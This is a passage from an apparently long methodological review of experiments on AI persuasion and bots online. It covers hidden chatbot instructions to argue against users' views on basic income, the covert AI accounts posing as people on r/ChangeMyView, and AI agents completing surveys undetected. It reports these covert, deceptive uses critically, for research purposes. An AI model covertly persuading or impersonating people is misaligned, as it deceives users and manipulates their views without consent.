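For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot app similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the app for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions.

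For eight weeks, 1,422 participants used an app whose chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The chatbot was told to raise UBI only where it fitted, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other 1,738 participants used the same app without these instructions. At the end, 632 of this second group were assigned to have one openly persuasive conversation about UBI inside a survey, while everyone else chatted about autumn. The team could therefore compare survey and field effects in the same population.

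The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval: 0 to 0.069). A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The single overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, stealth persuasion would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point (interval: −1.6 to 3.7), and the overt conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

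One reason for the gap is that many people never heard the argument. The team had expected nearly every treated participant to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. The team then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's app, which brought the share to 60% by the end. The chatbot had few chances to bring up UBI because only 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems. Most other political topics would have offered even fewer chances, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

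Some of the conversations that mentioned UBI did not argue the assigned side. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share who had heard that side at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share estimates the effect on the people who heard the argument because of the instructions:

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

The calculation assumes that the instructions could affect attitudes only through those conversations. If rare exposure explained the whole gap, the result would be close to 0.36. The actual result is about a fifth of that, so something else also weakened the effect.

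Timing probably explains part of the difference. People answered questions about UBI immediately after the overt conversation, but weeks after many of the stealth conversations. In a pilot on the same app, a hidden instruction to defend social media moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. If the overt UBI effect faded at that rate, or at the one-month rate in the British survey, it would fall to between 0.13 and 0.21, which is still two to three times the stealth figure.

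The stealth argument was also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. More of these brief mentions did not seem to persuade people more. Velez and colleagues used earlier conversations to predict which participants would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their attitudes moved no further.

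A company willing to be less subtle could probably persuade users more, but they might notice. Even these restrained instructions made participants slightly more likely to say the app was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. However, the team chose UBI because it expected attitudes on the topic to be easy to move. The experiment provides good evidence about brief, hidden arguments in an assistant, but much weaker evidence about accounts that argue openly in a forum.

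### Did the control group hear the arguments elsewhere?

Fewer than 1% of participants whose app lacked the hidden instructions heard it argue against their view of UBI. But that count covers only the study's own app. Some participants already used other chatbots and could keep using them during the study. Those chatbots are this experiment's equivalent of the background bots on a forum.

If both groups used outside chatbots equally, the comparison would still be fair, but it would measure the stealth effect on top of theirs, which might be smaller than the effect on people who used no other chatbot. Suppose a fifth of each group heard the same case about UBI from another chatbot, and hearing it twice had no more effect than hearing it once. The measured effect would be a fifth too small, and the effect without other chatbots would be about 0.043 instead of 0.034. To explain a tenfold gap,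 outside chatbots would have to reach most participants with these arguments, which seems unlikely for a topic people so rarely raise.

If the hidden instructions affected how people used other chatbots, the added effect would not measure the persuasiveness of the app's arguments alone. For example, a participant who found the app biased might have asked ChatGPT for a second opinion on UBI, and the added effect would include that reaction. Treated participants sent about as many messages on the app as the others, so there is no sign that they left it in large numbers, but the message count doesn't measure whether they checked its claims elsewhere.

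### Covert AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView. In this Reddit community of almost four million people, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind, even partly, awards a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft of the results, describes the design.

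The system picked new posts that a language model could answer without knowing about recent events, and randomly assigned each one to one of three conditions. In the Generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the Personalization condition, they also saw another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's history. In the Community Aligned condition, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the replies. For each post, the system generated 16 replies, a model chose the best through a knockout tournament, and an AI account posted it.

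| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, Personalization | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Random assignment supports comparisons among the three AI conditions. Using personal information made no detectable difference, which fits the very small benefit of tailoring in the British survey. Imitating the community's successful comments roughly halved the success rate.

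The comparison with people, which made the experiment famous, was not randomised, because people chose where to comment. The baseline is the share of top-level human comments that earned a delta. The draft counted a human comment as earning one if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it, which favours people, but busy threads lower the human rate for reasons unrelated to persuasiveness.

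Suppose one post attracts five human comments and another attracts 95, and each poster awards one delta. The human success rate is 2 out of 100, or 2%. Suppose an AI also writes one comment under each post, with the same chance of success as a typical human comment there. Its chances are 20% and about 1%, so its average success rate is 10.5%, about five times the human baseline, even though it is no more persuasive. The baseline gives each comment equal weight, while the AI's rate gives each post equal weight. This example is extreme, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of the real gap arises this way.

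The researchers found similar results after allowing for how quickly each comment followed the post. They also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and the Personalization condition ranked in the 99th percentile. That rules out the explanation that careless commenters lowered the human average. It doesn't solve the problem of crowded threads, because active users also choose which discussions to join.

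Deleted posts may also have biased the results. The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covered only the 478 that were not later deleted. If posters who were not persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. In the worst case, none of the 583 missing posts would have produced a delta, and the overall AI success rate would fall from about 15% to 7%. Deletion could also bias the comparison among the three AI conditions if some kinds of reply led more people to delete their posts.

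The experiment also had no untreated group, so it can't show how many posters would have changed their minds anyway. A poster who gave the AI a delta might have given one to a person instead. Some posters may not have been people. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) notes that community members asked how the researchers could know they weren't dealing with other automated accounts.

Sources give different figures for the experiment's size. Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed a public archive of 1,532 comments by 33 accounts in 1,515 threads, while The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments. The draft describes the experiment as still running, which may explain its lower count of 1,061 posts.

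*META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the post that disclosed the experiment to the community, listed 13 accounts that were still active and said that Reddit had already removed others for breaking its rules. If the archive's count of 33 is complete, Reddit had removed about 20. The draft reports that no user had raised the suspicion that AI wrote the comments, but Reddit had evidently noticed something about the accounts. The moderators also said that the researchers had switched during the experiment from the planned values-based arguments to personalized and fine-tuned ones, so any results from before and after the switch would describe different treatments.

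According to the dates in Jaidka and Ahmed's introduction, the experiment had already ended when the researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, and the moderators did not tell the community until April 26. Jaidka and Ahmed nevertheless write in their abstract that a backlash halted the experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but warned the principal investigator.

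### Awards and reply bots

The Reddit award experiment by Oda and colleagues did have a randomly chosen group that received nothing, but it tested a much weaker intervention, which was a badge and a message of at most 100 characters. The message either praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the contribution had won a lottery. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the team selected posts and comments by relatively inexperienced users in 12 communities that mostly offered advice or general knowledge. Each of the nine conditions had 263 to 275 posts and comments.

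The results were mostly null, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reddit users post in bursts, which makes activity over 12 hours very noisy, and the team says its sample may have been too small for nine conditions. An earlier Reddit experiment found that awards encouraged people to post more. It used anonymous awards and only two conditions, and its sample was three times as large.

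Reddit also changed the treatment while the experiment was running. Six months after it began, Reddit "shadow-banned" two of the research accounts that posed as people, which normally means hiding an account's activity from other users without telling its owner. About halfway through data collection, Reddit changed how it notifies users about awards. Random assignment continued throughout, so the control group remained a fair comparison. But these events created unobserved differences in the treatment, and any award the recipient never noticed would have pulled the estimated effect towards zero.

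Oda and colleagues also looked for indirect effects by counting the votes and replies that recipients' later contributions attracted from other users. People whom an apparently human account had praised for their moral integrity received more votes than the control group (p = 0.048), but with so many comparisons, this could easily be due to chance. The counts measure how other users responded to the recipients, so they can't establish whether seeing the badge changed what bystanders did. To study bystanders, the team had considered posting an AI-written public comment with each award, but gave up because GPT-4's comments were too generic and repetitive to pass as human.

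*Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models and Realistic Bot Accounts* (Askari, Chhabra and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment on Twitter. For two weeks in early 2023, 28 bots replied to people who had tweeted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle. Each reply linked to a news organization and encouraged the user to follow it. Among 28,457 users, those who received replies followed slightly more news accounts than the control group. Replies from bots with female profiles also made users more likely to like news posts. Most of the effects were small and limited to users who already tweeted about politics. The bots used GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards, and they promoted news without arguing for an opinion.

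### What the designs have in common

| Experiment | Unit randomized | What the control group could see | Who produced the outcome | Spillover to other people measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Participant | No persuasive conversation | Participants, in a survey | No |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Participant, at each session | A neutral chat | Participants, in a survey or by donating | No |
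| Velez and colleagues | Participant | The same app without the hidden instructions, and any other chatbots they used | Participants, in a survey | No |
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | Reddit post | No untreated group; AI comments were public | Posters, by awarding deltas | No |
| Oda and colleagues | Reddit post or comment | Badges on other people's contributions, but not the messages | Recipients, by posting; other users, by voting and replying | Partly |
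| Askari and colleagues | Twitter user | Public bot replies to other users | Users, by following, liking and tweeting | Not among the main outcomes |

The results in the table can't all be compared on one scale. A delta is a public statement that a comment changed someone's view, an award contains no political argument, and following a newspaper is not a change of opinion. None of the three experiments on Reddit and Twitter compared the attitudes of people who encountered AI accounts with those of a randomly chosen group who did not.

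The tenfold gap in the UBI experiment is therefore the best available comparison of survey and field effects, but it comes from a private assistant and may not apply to a forum. It can be much easier to expose people to an argument on a forum. Posters on r/ChangeMyView ask for counterarguments, so an AI account there doesn't have to wait for someone to mention the economy. In most other communities, though, people can ignore a stranger's reply more easily than an answer from an assistant they have just consulted.

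A forum reply can also influence people other than the one it addresses, which the survey figures leave out. In an older experiment, reported in *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media*, Mønsted and colleagues (2017) used 39 coordinated Twitter bots to spread hashtags. The spread fitted a model in which people are more likely to join in after hearing from several different accounts. If opinions spread similarly, a few AI accounts that each persuade almost nobody directly could still have an effect together, and comparing individual users who did and did not receive a reply could miss much of it.

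## How do other automated accounts distort the comparison?

*Contamination* is the distortion of a comparison by background bots, and random assignment deals with only part of it. Users in a study may have encountered bots before it began, and some may be bots themselves. Bots may also cast the votes and write the replies that the study counts. They can react to the evaluated agents, make people distrust strangers in general, and prompt the platform to remove accounts, including the researchers' own.

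### Control users have already heard the argument

Imagine that a user's support for the congestion charge rises by $R(d)$ points after the user meets $d$ automated accounts that argue for it, where

$$R(d) = \frac{12d}{d+5}$$

The formula is invented, but its shape is plausible. The first few accounts have the most influence, and no number of them can raise support by more than 12 points. If the forum already has five such bots and the researchers add one agent, the curve gives three different effects:

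| Comparison | Calculation | Effect | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on a platform without bots | $R(1) - R(0)$ | 2.0 points | Effect on a bot-free platform |
| One agent joins five bots | $R(6) - R(5)$ | 0.55 points | Added effect |
| All six accounts against none | $R(6) - R(0)$ | 6.5 points | Effect of all automation together |

A randomized experiment on this forum would measure an effect of 0.55 points, because treated users meet six automated accounts and control users meet five. The team could correctly conclude that adding its agent changes little, but not that the forum's automated accounts are harmless or that the agent is unpersuasive. The same agent would be almost four times as effective on a platform with no other automated accounts.

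The added effect depends on how bots are distributed across users, as well as on the average number that users meet. If half the users meet no bots and half meet ten, the average is still five. But the agent adds 2.0 points for the first half and 0.25 for the second, so the average added effect is 1.1 points, twice as large as before.

Background bots can also make an agent more influential. Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, describe the "validity effect", in which repeated exposure to a false claim makes people believe it more. The hashtag experiment by Mønsted and colleagues suggested a similar pattern. Influence that needs repeated exposure could follow the curve $12d^2/(d^2+25)$, which starts slowly and then steepens. Five bots still raise support by 6 points, but an agent adds only 0.46 points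 on a platform with no bots and 1.08 points on one with five. A survey with a single chatbot would then underestimate the agent's effect on the forum.

### Some of the subjects are bots

If a share $q$ of the subjects are bots, the experiment estimates a mixture:

$$\text{estimate} = (1-q) \times \text{effect on people} + q \times \text{effect on bots}$$

If the effect on people is 4 points and bots make up a share $q = 0.2$ of the accounts, the estimate is 3.2 points when the bots don't react to the agents and 5.2 when they react by 10 points. Dividing by 0.8, the share of accounts run by people, gives the correct 4 points in the first case, but in the second it gives 6.5, which increases the error. A team therefore needs to know how bots respond as well as how many there are.

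The value of $q$ depends on what the team samples. On the congestion-charge forum, bots hold 5% of the accounts but write 20% of the posts. A team that randomizes posts, as the Zurich researchers did on r/ChangeMyView, would therefore have four times as many bots among its subjects as one that randomizes accounts. A bot that posts on a schedule would ignore the evaluated agents, but one that runs on a language model might answer them and politely concede the point, which would look like persuasion.

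Asking people directly in a survey is safer, but bots can fill in surveys too. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents each complete the same survey 40 times. Every agent failed at least one of the checks for bots, but no single check caught them all. Open-ended answers separated agents from humans best. The agents cost between almost nothing and $1.81 per survey, and the human participants earned £0.75, so running some of the agents would have been profitable. Rilla and colleagues cite estimates that such agents are still rare on most crowd-work platforms, but consider those estimates a poor guide to the future.

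AI answers can change the variation in results as well as the average. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that they vary less than human answers and can therefore inflate effects or hide differences between people. On the forum, bots that all answer alike could hide that the agents persuaded drivers but annoyed cyclists.

### Bots cast the votes and write the replies

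When the outcome is a count, bots can distort it even if every subject is a person. Suppose control posts get 10 votes from people and treated posts get 12, a difference of two votes, or 20%. If bots add 10 votes to every post, the totals are 20 and 22, so the difference is still two votes but the increase falls to 10%. If bots instead add one vote for every two human votes, the totals are 15 and 18, which preserves the 20% increase but raises the difference to three votes. A team that doesn't know how the bots behave can't tell whether to trust the difference or the percentage.

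Automated accounts can also inflate reply counts. WikiTextBot on Reddit automatically answered posts that contained a Wikipedia link with a summary of the page, according to ScienceBlog's *Social Media Bots Create More Chatter But Less Meaningful Conversation, Research Shows*. If the evaluated agents cite Wikipedia, such a bot would add replies to treated threads even if no person had read those threads.

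Some teams study only the threads or users that responded, which introduces another bias. Coppock (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers emailed election officials under Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The friendliness of the answers can't be compared fairly, because different sets of officials answered each group of emails. The award experiment by Oda and colleagues has a similar weakness. The team measured the tone of recipients' writing only in the 545 of 2,442 cases where the user wrote at least 50 words both before and after the award, even though the award could have affected how much they wrote. The team also found that recipients who sent a thank-you message posted more than the whole control group. This is weak evidence that awards increase posting, because people who send thank-you messages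 are probably more active anyway.

### Background bots react to the agents

Random assignment determines which users get replies from the evaluated agents, but not how other bots react. Those bots make the agents look more persuasive than they are when they repeat the agents' arguments, and less persuasive when they attack them. Either reaction counts as part of the added effect, and the comparison measures it correctly if it reaches only the treated group.

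Other bots distort the comparison more when their reaction to the agents also changes what control users see. On the earlier curve $R(d) = 12d/(d+5)$, with five bots per user and half of the users treated, everyone starts at 6.0 points. If one bot leaves each control user's threads to follow the agents into a treated user's threads, treated users meet seven automated accounts and rise to 7.0 points, while control users meet four and fall to 5.3. The team reports an effect of 1.7 points, but average support across the forum rises by only 0.17 points, a tenth of the reported effect.

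### People who expect bots trust everyone less

Bots can also change how people interact with one another. ScienceBlog describes an analysis of nearly 70 million Reddit posts from 2005 to 2019 by researchers at Notre Dame and the University of Georgia. As bots became more active, people interacted with a wider variety of other people but had fewer back-and-forth discussions. The analysis was observational, so other changes on Reddit could have contributed. But if bots do shorten long exchanges, they remove the setting in which AI was most persuasive in the British survey.

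People also see bots where there are none. Participants in a 2023 Indiana University study overestimated how common bots were and how well they could spot them, according to the Ukrainian outlet Texty in *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"). They also thought other people were more vulnerable to bots than they were.

The best evidence on whom people suspect of being bots comes from Botometer, a public tool that scores Twitter accounts for signs of automation. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) analyzed about 1.2 million checks that the public made between September 2020 and June 2023. The checked accounts had a median age of 1,418 days, compared with 728 for Twitter accounts in general, and almost four times as many followers, so they didn't fit the stereotype of bots as new, empty profiles. They were also more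 likely to post about politics or cryptocurrency. Among accounts that at least five people checked on the same day, those mostly arguing in replies had the lowest bot scores, which suggests that many were human. A check doesn't prove suspicion, and Botometer's users were mostly interested in English-language accounts. Still, the people most likely to discuss a congestion charge seem to be the kind others mistake for bots.

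In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into online discussion groups of five and gave some groups AI tools that helped them write comments. Participants suspected 38% to 44% of the others of using AI in groups with the tools, and still suspected 14% in groups without them. Every tool also led to more "dislike" reactions. The participants were all people, so the experiment is evidence about AI-assisted writing more than about bots.

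Suspicion made arguments less persuasive in two experiments that Orchinik and Rand (2026) describe in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They had 3,208 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued against their political views, and first warned some of them that AI models can have motives to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut attitude change by 48% (95% interval: 37% to 60%). Adding which side the chatbot would argue to the warning made no detectable difference. Every group talked with a persuasive chatbot, so some of the attitude change may have been extreme answers drifting back towards the middle. The true reduction in persuasion could therefore be larger than 48%.

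Other warnings have had less effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered people discussing a personal conflict. The more explicit labels slightly lowered trust in the chatbot but had little effect on its influence. People may be more willing to discount a chatbot that argues against them than one that takes their side. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a British survey experiment, found that labelling a text as AI-generated made it seem less accurate but had limited effects on other judgements. A label only identifies the source, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning told people that the source might be trying to manipulate them.

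Forum users aren't told which accounts are bots, so they may come to doubt everyone. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and told them that some were AI-written. This lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) argues that Amazon's bookshop is such a mixture, and a forum with bots is one too. In interviews for *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI writing help in mental health forums, participants expected people to start doubting replies written without AI.

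Suspicion that users had before the study affects both groups equally. If it halves the agents' influence, as the warning roughly did, an effect of 4 points becomes 2. Suspicion that the agents cause is harder to handle. Clumsy AI replies could lead treated users to dismiss real people who support the charge, so that the agents lower support overall. If control users read the same threads, their support would fall too, and the comparison would understate the drop.

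Labelling some bots could make the unlabelled ones more credible. According to the paper on face evaluation, when platforms put warnings on only some items, people find the rest more credible. A covert agent might therefore be more persuasive on a platform that labels most of its bots.

### The platform removes the researchers' accounts

During Oda and colleagues' experiment, Reddit shadow-banned only accounts that posed as people, which weakened one side of the comparison between human and bot awards. Hutchinson reports that Reddit now also asks accounts that look automated to verify themselves.

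Accounts that attract attention are probably most at risk of suspension. Elmas found that Twitter had suspended 22% of the accounts that drew suspicion from several people on the same day, compared with about 13% of all the accounts that people checked. The gap remained after adjusting for bot score, followers and political content. The suspensions may have had other causes, but an agent that argues forcefully about politics is likely to attract both suspicion and moderators' attention.

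Removals usually make an agent look less persuasive, and they can reverse a ranking. Suppose a forceful agent moves readers by 5 points and a mild one by 4. If the platform removes 40% of the forceful agent's replies and 10% of the mild agent's before anyone reads them, the measured effects are 3.0 and 3.6. The mild agent has more influence on this platform under its current moderation, even though the forceful agent's replies are more persuasive when people read them. The team can't fix this by dropping users who never saw their reply, because moderators may have removed the most replies from heated threads, where people are hardest to persuade.

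### What random assignment balances

Random assignment balances the two groups, on average, on everything that existed before the study, but not on what happens afterwards in response to the agents.

| Source of contamination | Same in both groups on average? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Bots that users meet regardless of the study | Yes | The result is an added effect at today's saturation |
| Bots among the subjects | Yes | The result mixes people with bots |
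| Bot votes that ignore the treatment | Yes | Differences are correct but noisier, and percentages are too small |
| Bot votes and replies that respond to the treatment | No | Counts can change when people's behaviour doesn't |
| Bots that follow agents out of control threads | No | The control group no longer shows the platform without agents |
| Suspicion from before the study | Yes | The agents have less influence than they would among trusting users |
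| Suspicion that the agents cause | No | It is part of the agents' effect, unless it spreads to control users |
| Removal of the agents' accounts | No | The result combines persuasiveness with enforcement |

Balance between the groups makes the estimate of the added effect valid only for the platform and time studied. On the curve used above, the same agent adds 2.0 points where users meet no other bots, 0.55 where they meet five and 0.09 where they meet twenty. Flawless experiments in these three settings could therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20.

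The background also changes over time on a single platform. Karami and colleagues found that most of Twitter's measures against health misinformation reduced bot activity for years, but may not have had a significant effect on people. In Elmas's data, cases of several people checking the same account on one day rose from 21 per month before October 2021 to 75 per month afterwards. Oda and colleagues suggest that Reddit's overhaul of its awards and growing cynicism about AI may explain why they could not replicate an earlier study's positive result.

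### Throwing out suspected bots

The obvious remedy is to remove accounts that look like bots before comparing the groups, but this is only safe if the treatment can't affect which accounts get removed. Removal can also change the results. *Censorship in Democracy* (2024) studied how a ban on certain news outlets affected Twitter users, and leaving out likely bots changed the estimated effect for the users who had shared the most slanted content.

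*Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test on Microsoft's MSN website in which a bot filter reversed the result. A team increased the number of cards in a rotating display of images from 12 to 16 and expected people to use it more, but the data showed them using it less. Some people had used the new version so much that their activity resembled a bot's, and the filter had deleted them from the data. After the team fixed this, the result became positive.

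The error can also go in the opposite direction. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) describes a website whose filter flagged visitors who did too much in a short time. One experiment made the site slower, so bots took longer over each action and the filter missed them. That inflated the number of visitors in other experiments running at the same time.

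The same thing could happen on the congestion-charge forum. Say that all 1,000 subjects are people. Without AI replies, each group of 500 has an average support of 55, with 100 heavy posters averaging 75 and 400 light posters averaging 50. The agents raise everyone's support by 3 points. They also draw the heavy posters into long arguments, and a bot filter flags 50 of them in the treated group but nobody in the control group. After those 50 are removed, the other 450 treated users average 55.8, so the measured effect is 0.8 points instead of 3.

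Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, give a general formula for this bias. With only one hidden difference between users, here whether they are heavy posters, it reduces to

$$\text{measured effect} = \text{true effect} + \gamma\left(p_{\text{treated}} - p_{\text{control}}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the difference in support between heavy and light posters, and each $p$ is the share of heavy posters left in a group after the filter. On the forum, this gives $3 + 25 \times (0.11 - 0.20) = 0.8$. The bias can go in either direction and be of any size, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Montgomery and colleagues found that about a quarter of 75 experimental papers in leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 had dropped subjects for reasons that the treatment might have affected.

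Microsoft checks for such problems by testing whether group sizes match the design, and raises an alarm if chance would produce the mismatch less than once in 2,000 tests. About 6% of its experiments fail this test. The test works well with millions of users but poorly on a small forum. A gap at least as large as 450 versus 500 would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it would not trigger the alarm. The forum team would need about 4,600 users for the same proportional loss to trigger it.

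A safer filter uses only information from before the study, or features that the treatment can't change. *Do Price Ranges Increase Click-throughs?* (2016) removed visitors whose software identified itself as a bot. The treatment is unlikely to affect that identification, but this filter misses bots that pretend to be ordinary browsers. The paper also used some cautious rules for less obvious bots. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), which tested a news recommender, excluded readers with more than 13 actions per minute. A recommender that made people click faster could have pushed some of them over that limit.

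If the forum team instead flagged 50 heavy posters in each group from their behaviour in the previous month, the measured effect would be the correct 3 points, but it would describe a population with fewer heavy posters, whose arguments may matter most. Asking users to prove that they are human before the study could make them more suspicious of the replies that follow. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) shows that questions asked before a treatment can change how people respond to it.

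If the team still has the flagged users' answers, it can include everyone and accept some dilution by bots. If the platform has deleted the accounts, the answers may be gone. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) had a similar problem, as 32 people dropped out of conversations with a debunking chatbot and only three dropped out of conversations on an irrelevant topic. Its first analysis assumed that the chatbot had no effect on those who left. Its second calculated *Lee bounds* by removing the highest or lowest answers from the more complete group until both groups had lost the same share. This method assumes that the treatment doesn't make some people more likely to leave and others less likely. On the forum, removing the 50 most supportive control users gives an effect of 3.0 points, and removing the 50 least supportive gives 0.2. The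 true effect lies between these figures, but they are too far apart for the team to know whether its agents had much influence.

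## How does influence that spreads between users bias the estimate?

Treated users' posts would influence control users even on a forum without background bots. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Trencséni, 2026) works out how this affects an A/B test and checks the result on simulated networks of up to a billion users. The model describes how much people post, so applying it to their beliefs requires further assumptions.

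### When posts lead to more posts

In the model, the number of posts that user $i$ writes per day settles at

$$c_i = \lambda + \delta z_i + \nu \sum_{j} c_j$$

where the sum runs over the user's contacts. The baseline is $\lambda$, and $z_i$ is 1 for treated users and 0 for control users. The treatment directly prompts $\delta$ extra posts, and $\nu$ is the number of extra posts a user writes for each extra post they see.

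Suppose every forum user has 20 contacts, $\nu$ is 0.025, and the AI replies directly prompt each user who receives them to write one extra post a day. If all of a user's contacts write one more post, the user writes 20 × 0.025 = 0.5 more. When the agents reply to everyone, each user's daily output therefore rises by $x = 1 + 0.5x$, so $x = 2$. Half of this global effect comes from the AI replies and half from users responding to one another.

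If the agents reply to a random half of the forum, users write one extra post on average, including 0.5 prompted by seeing other users' extra posts. Treated users write 1.5 more posts than they otherwise would, and control users write 0.5 more. The difference in means is 1, half the global effect.

| Share of users treated | Extra posts per treated user | Extra posts per control user | Difference in means |
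|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 2.0 | (none left) | (none) |

The treated share doesn't matter because random assignment gives treated and control users the same proportion of treated contacts, on average. Write $D$ for the direct effect, $G$ for the global effect and $p$ for the treated share. Everyone gains $p(G-D)$ from other people's treatment, and treated users also gain $D$ from their own, so the difference in means is

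$$\left[D + p(G-D)\right] - p(G-D) = D$$

The test misses $G - D$ whatever share of users is treated. Most of this gap is what treated users would still gain from a full release if the test is small, and what control users have already gained if it is large.

### How much of the global effect the test captures

The size of the gap depends on $\nu$ and on a property of the network, $\rho$. Formally, $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, which records who sees whose posts. If everyone has about the same number of contacts, $\rho$ is roughly that number. The product $\nu\rho$ is then the number of further posts that one extra post prompts in the next round. Those prompt $(\nu\rho)^2$ more, and so on, which adds up to a global effect of $\delta/(1-\nu\rho)$. The test captures only about $\delta$, so

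$$\frac{\text{difference in means}}{\text{global effect}} \approx 1 - \nu\rho$$

The test captures half of the global effect when $\nu\rho$ is 0.5 and a tenth when it is 0.9. Trencséni simulated five kinds of artificial network, and the results closely matched this formula on the three without hubs (users with far more contacts than most). The captured share on those three was the same at every network size from 10,000 users upwards.

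Running the test for longer doesn't close the gap. If influence takes a day to pass from one user to the next, the global effect on the forum would be 1 post on the first day, 1.5 on the second and 1.75 on the third, approaching 2. The difference in means would stay at 1, because the later rounds of influence reach both groups equally. When $\nu\rho$ is 0.9, the global effect takes 29 days to reach 95% of its final size, and the difference in means is a smaller share of it each day.

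These results assume that each extra post has the same influence as the last. If people respond less to each additional post, Trencséni finds that a similar formula still works approximately, with a different measure of amplification in place of $\nu\rho$. The formula fails for behaviour that people adopt only once enough of their contacts have, such as joining a group chat. Below a critical treated share, such behaviour hardly spreads to the control group, and the test measures nearly all of the global effect. Above that share, almost everyone adopts the behaviour, so the test measures almost no effect. The hashtag experiment by Mønsted and colleagues suggests that some online behaviour needs this kind of repeated encouragement. If the difference in means shrinks as the treated share grows, the behaviour may be spreading this way.

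### What hubs and connected bots change

A single account with $k$ contacts makes $\rho$ at least $\sqrt{k}$. One account with 10,000 contacts therefore raises it to 100 or more, even if the average user has only 20. In Trencséni's two kinds of network with hubs, $\rho$ was 2.6 and 3.15 times the average number of contacts, $\bar k$. The captured share on such networks is roughly

$$\frac{1-\nu\rho}{1-\nu\rho+\nu\bar k}$$

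With $\nu = 0.015$ and an average of 20 contacts, the test captures about 70% of the global effect on a network without hubs, but about 42% on one where hubs make $\rho$ 2.6 times the average, even though each person responds to a post the same way in both. The largest hubs also grow with the network, so results from a small platform may not hold on a large one. All of these results come from random graphs, and Trencséni recommends simulating on the real network before relying on any particular figure.

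An automated account can have more contacts than any person, but whether it amplifies the agents' influence depends on how it behaves. Suppose all 1,000 forum users see one background bot's posts. If the bot posts on a fixed schedule, it adds the same amount to everyone's feed whether or not the evaluated agents are present. In the linear model, this changes neither the global effect nor the difference in means.

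Now suppose the bot reposts 1% of everything users write. If each user writes one more post, the bot makes ten extra reposts, and each user responds to those with 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 more posts. The earlier equation becomes $x = 1 + 0.5x + 0.25x$, so the global effect doubles from 2 to 4. The difference in means is still about 1. Removing this bot would halve the agents' global effect, but A/B tests before and after its removal would give nearly the same result. At a repost rate of 2%, the equation has no solution and posting would grow without limit, though real users would lose interest long before that happened.

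### From posts to beliefs

Someone with 200 contacts may read and write far more than someone with 20, but there is no reason to expect them to support a congestion charge ten times as strongly. For beliefs, it makes more sense to assume that people respond to the average opinion around them. Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014), in *Design and Analysis of Experiments in Networks*, analyze a model of this kind:

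$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta z_i + \gamma \times (\text{average } Y \text{ among } i\text{'s contacts})$$

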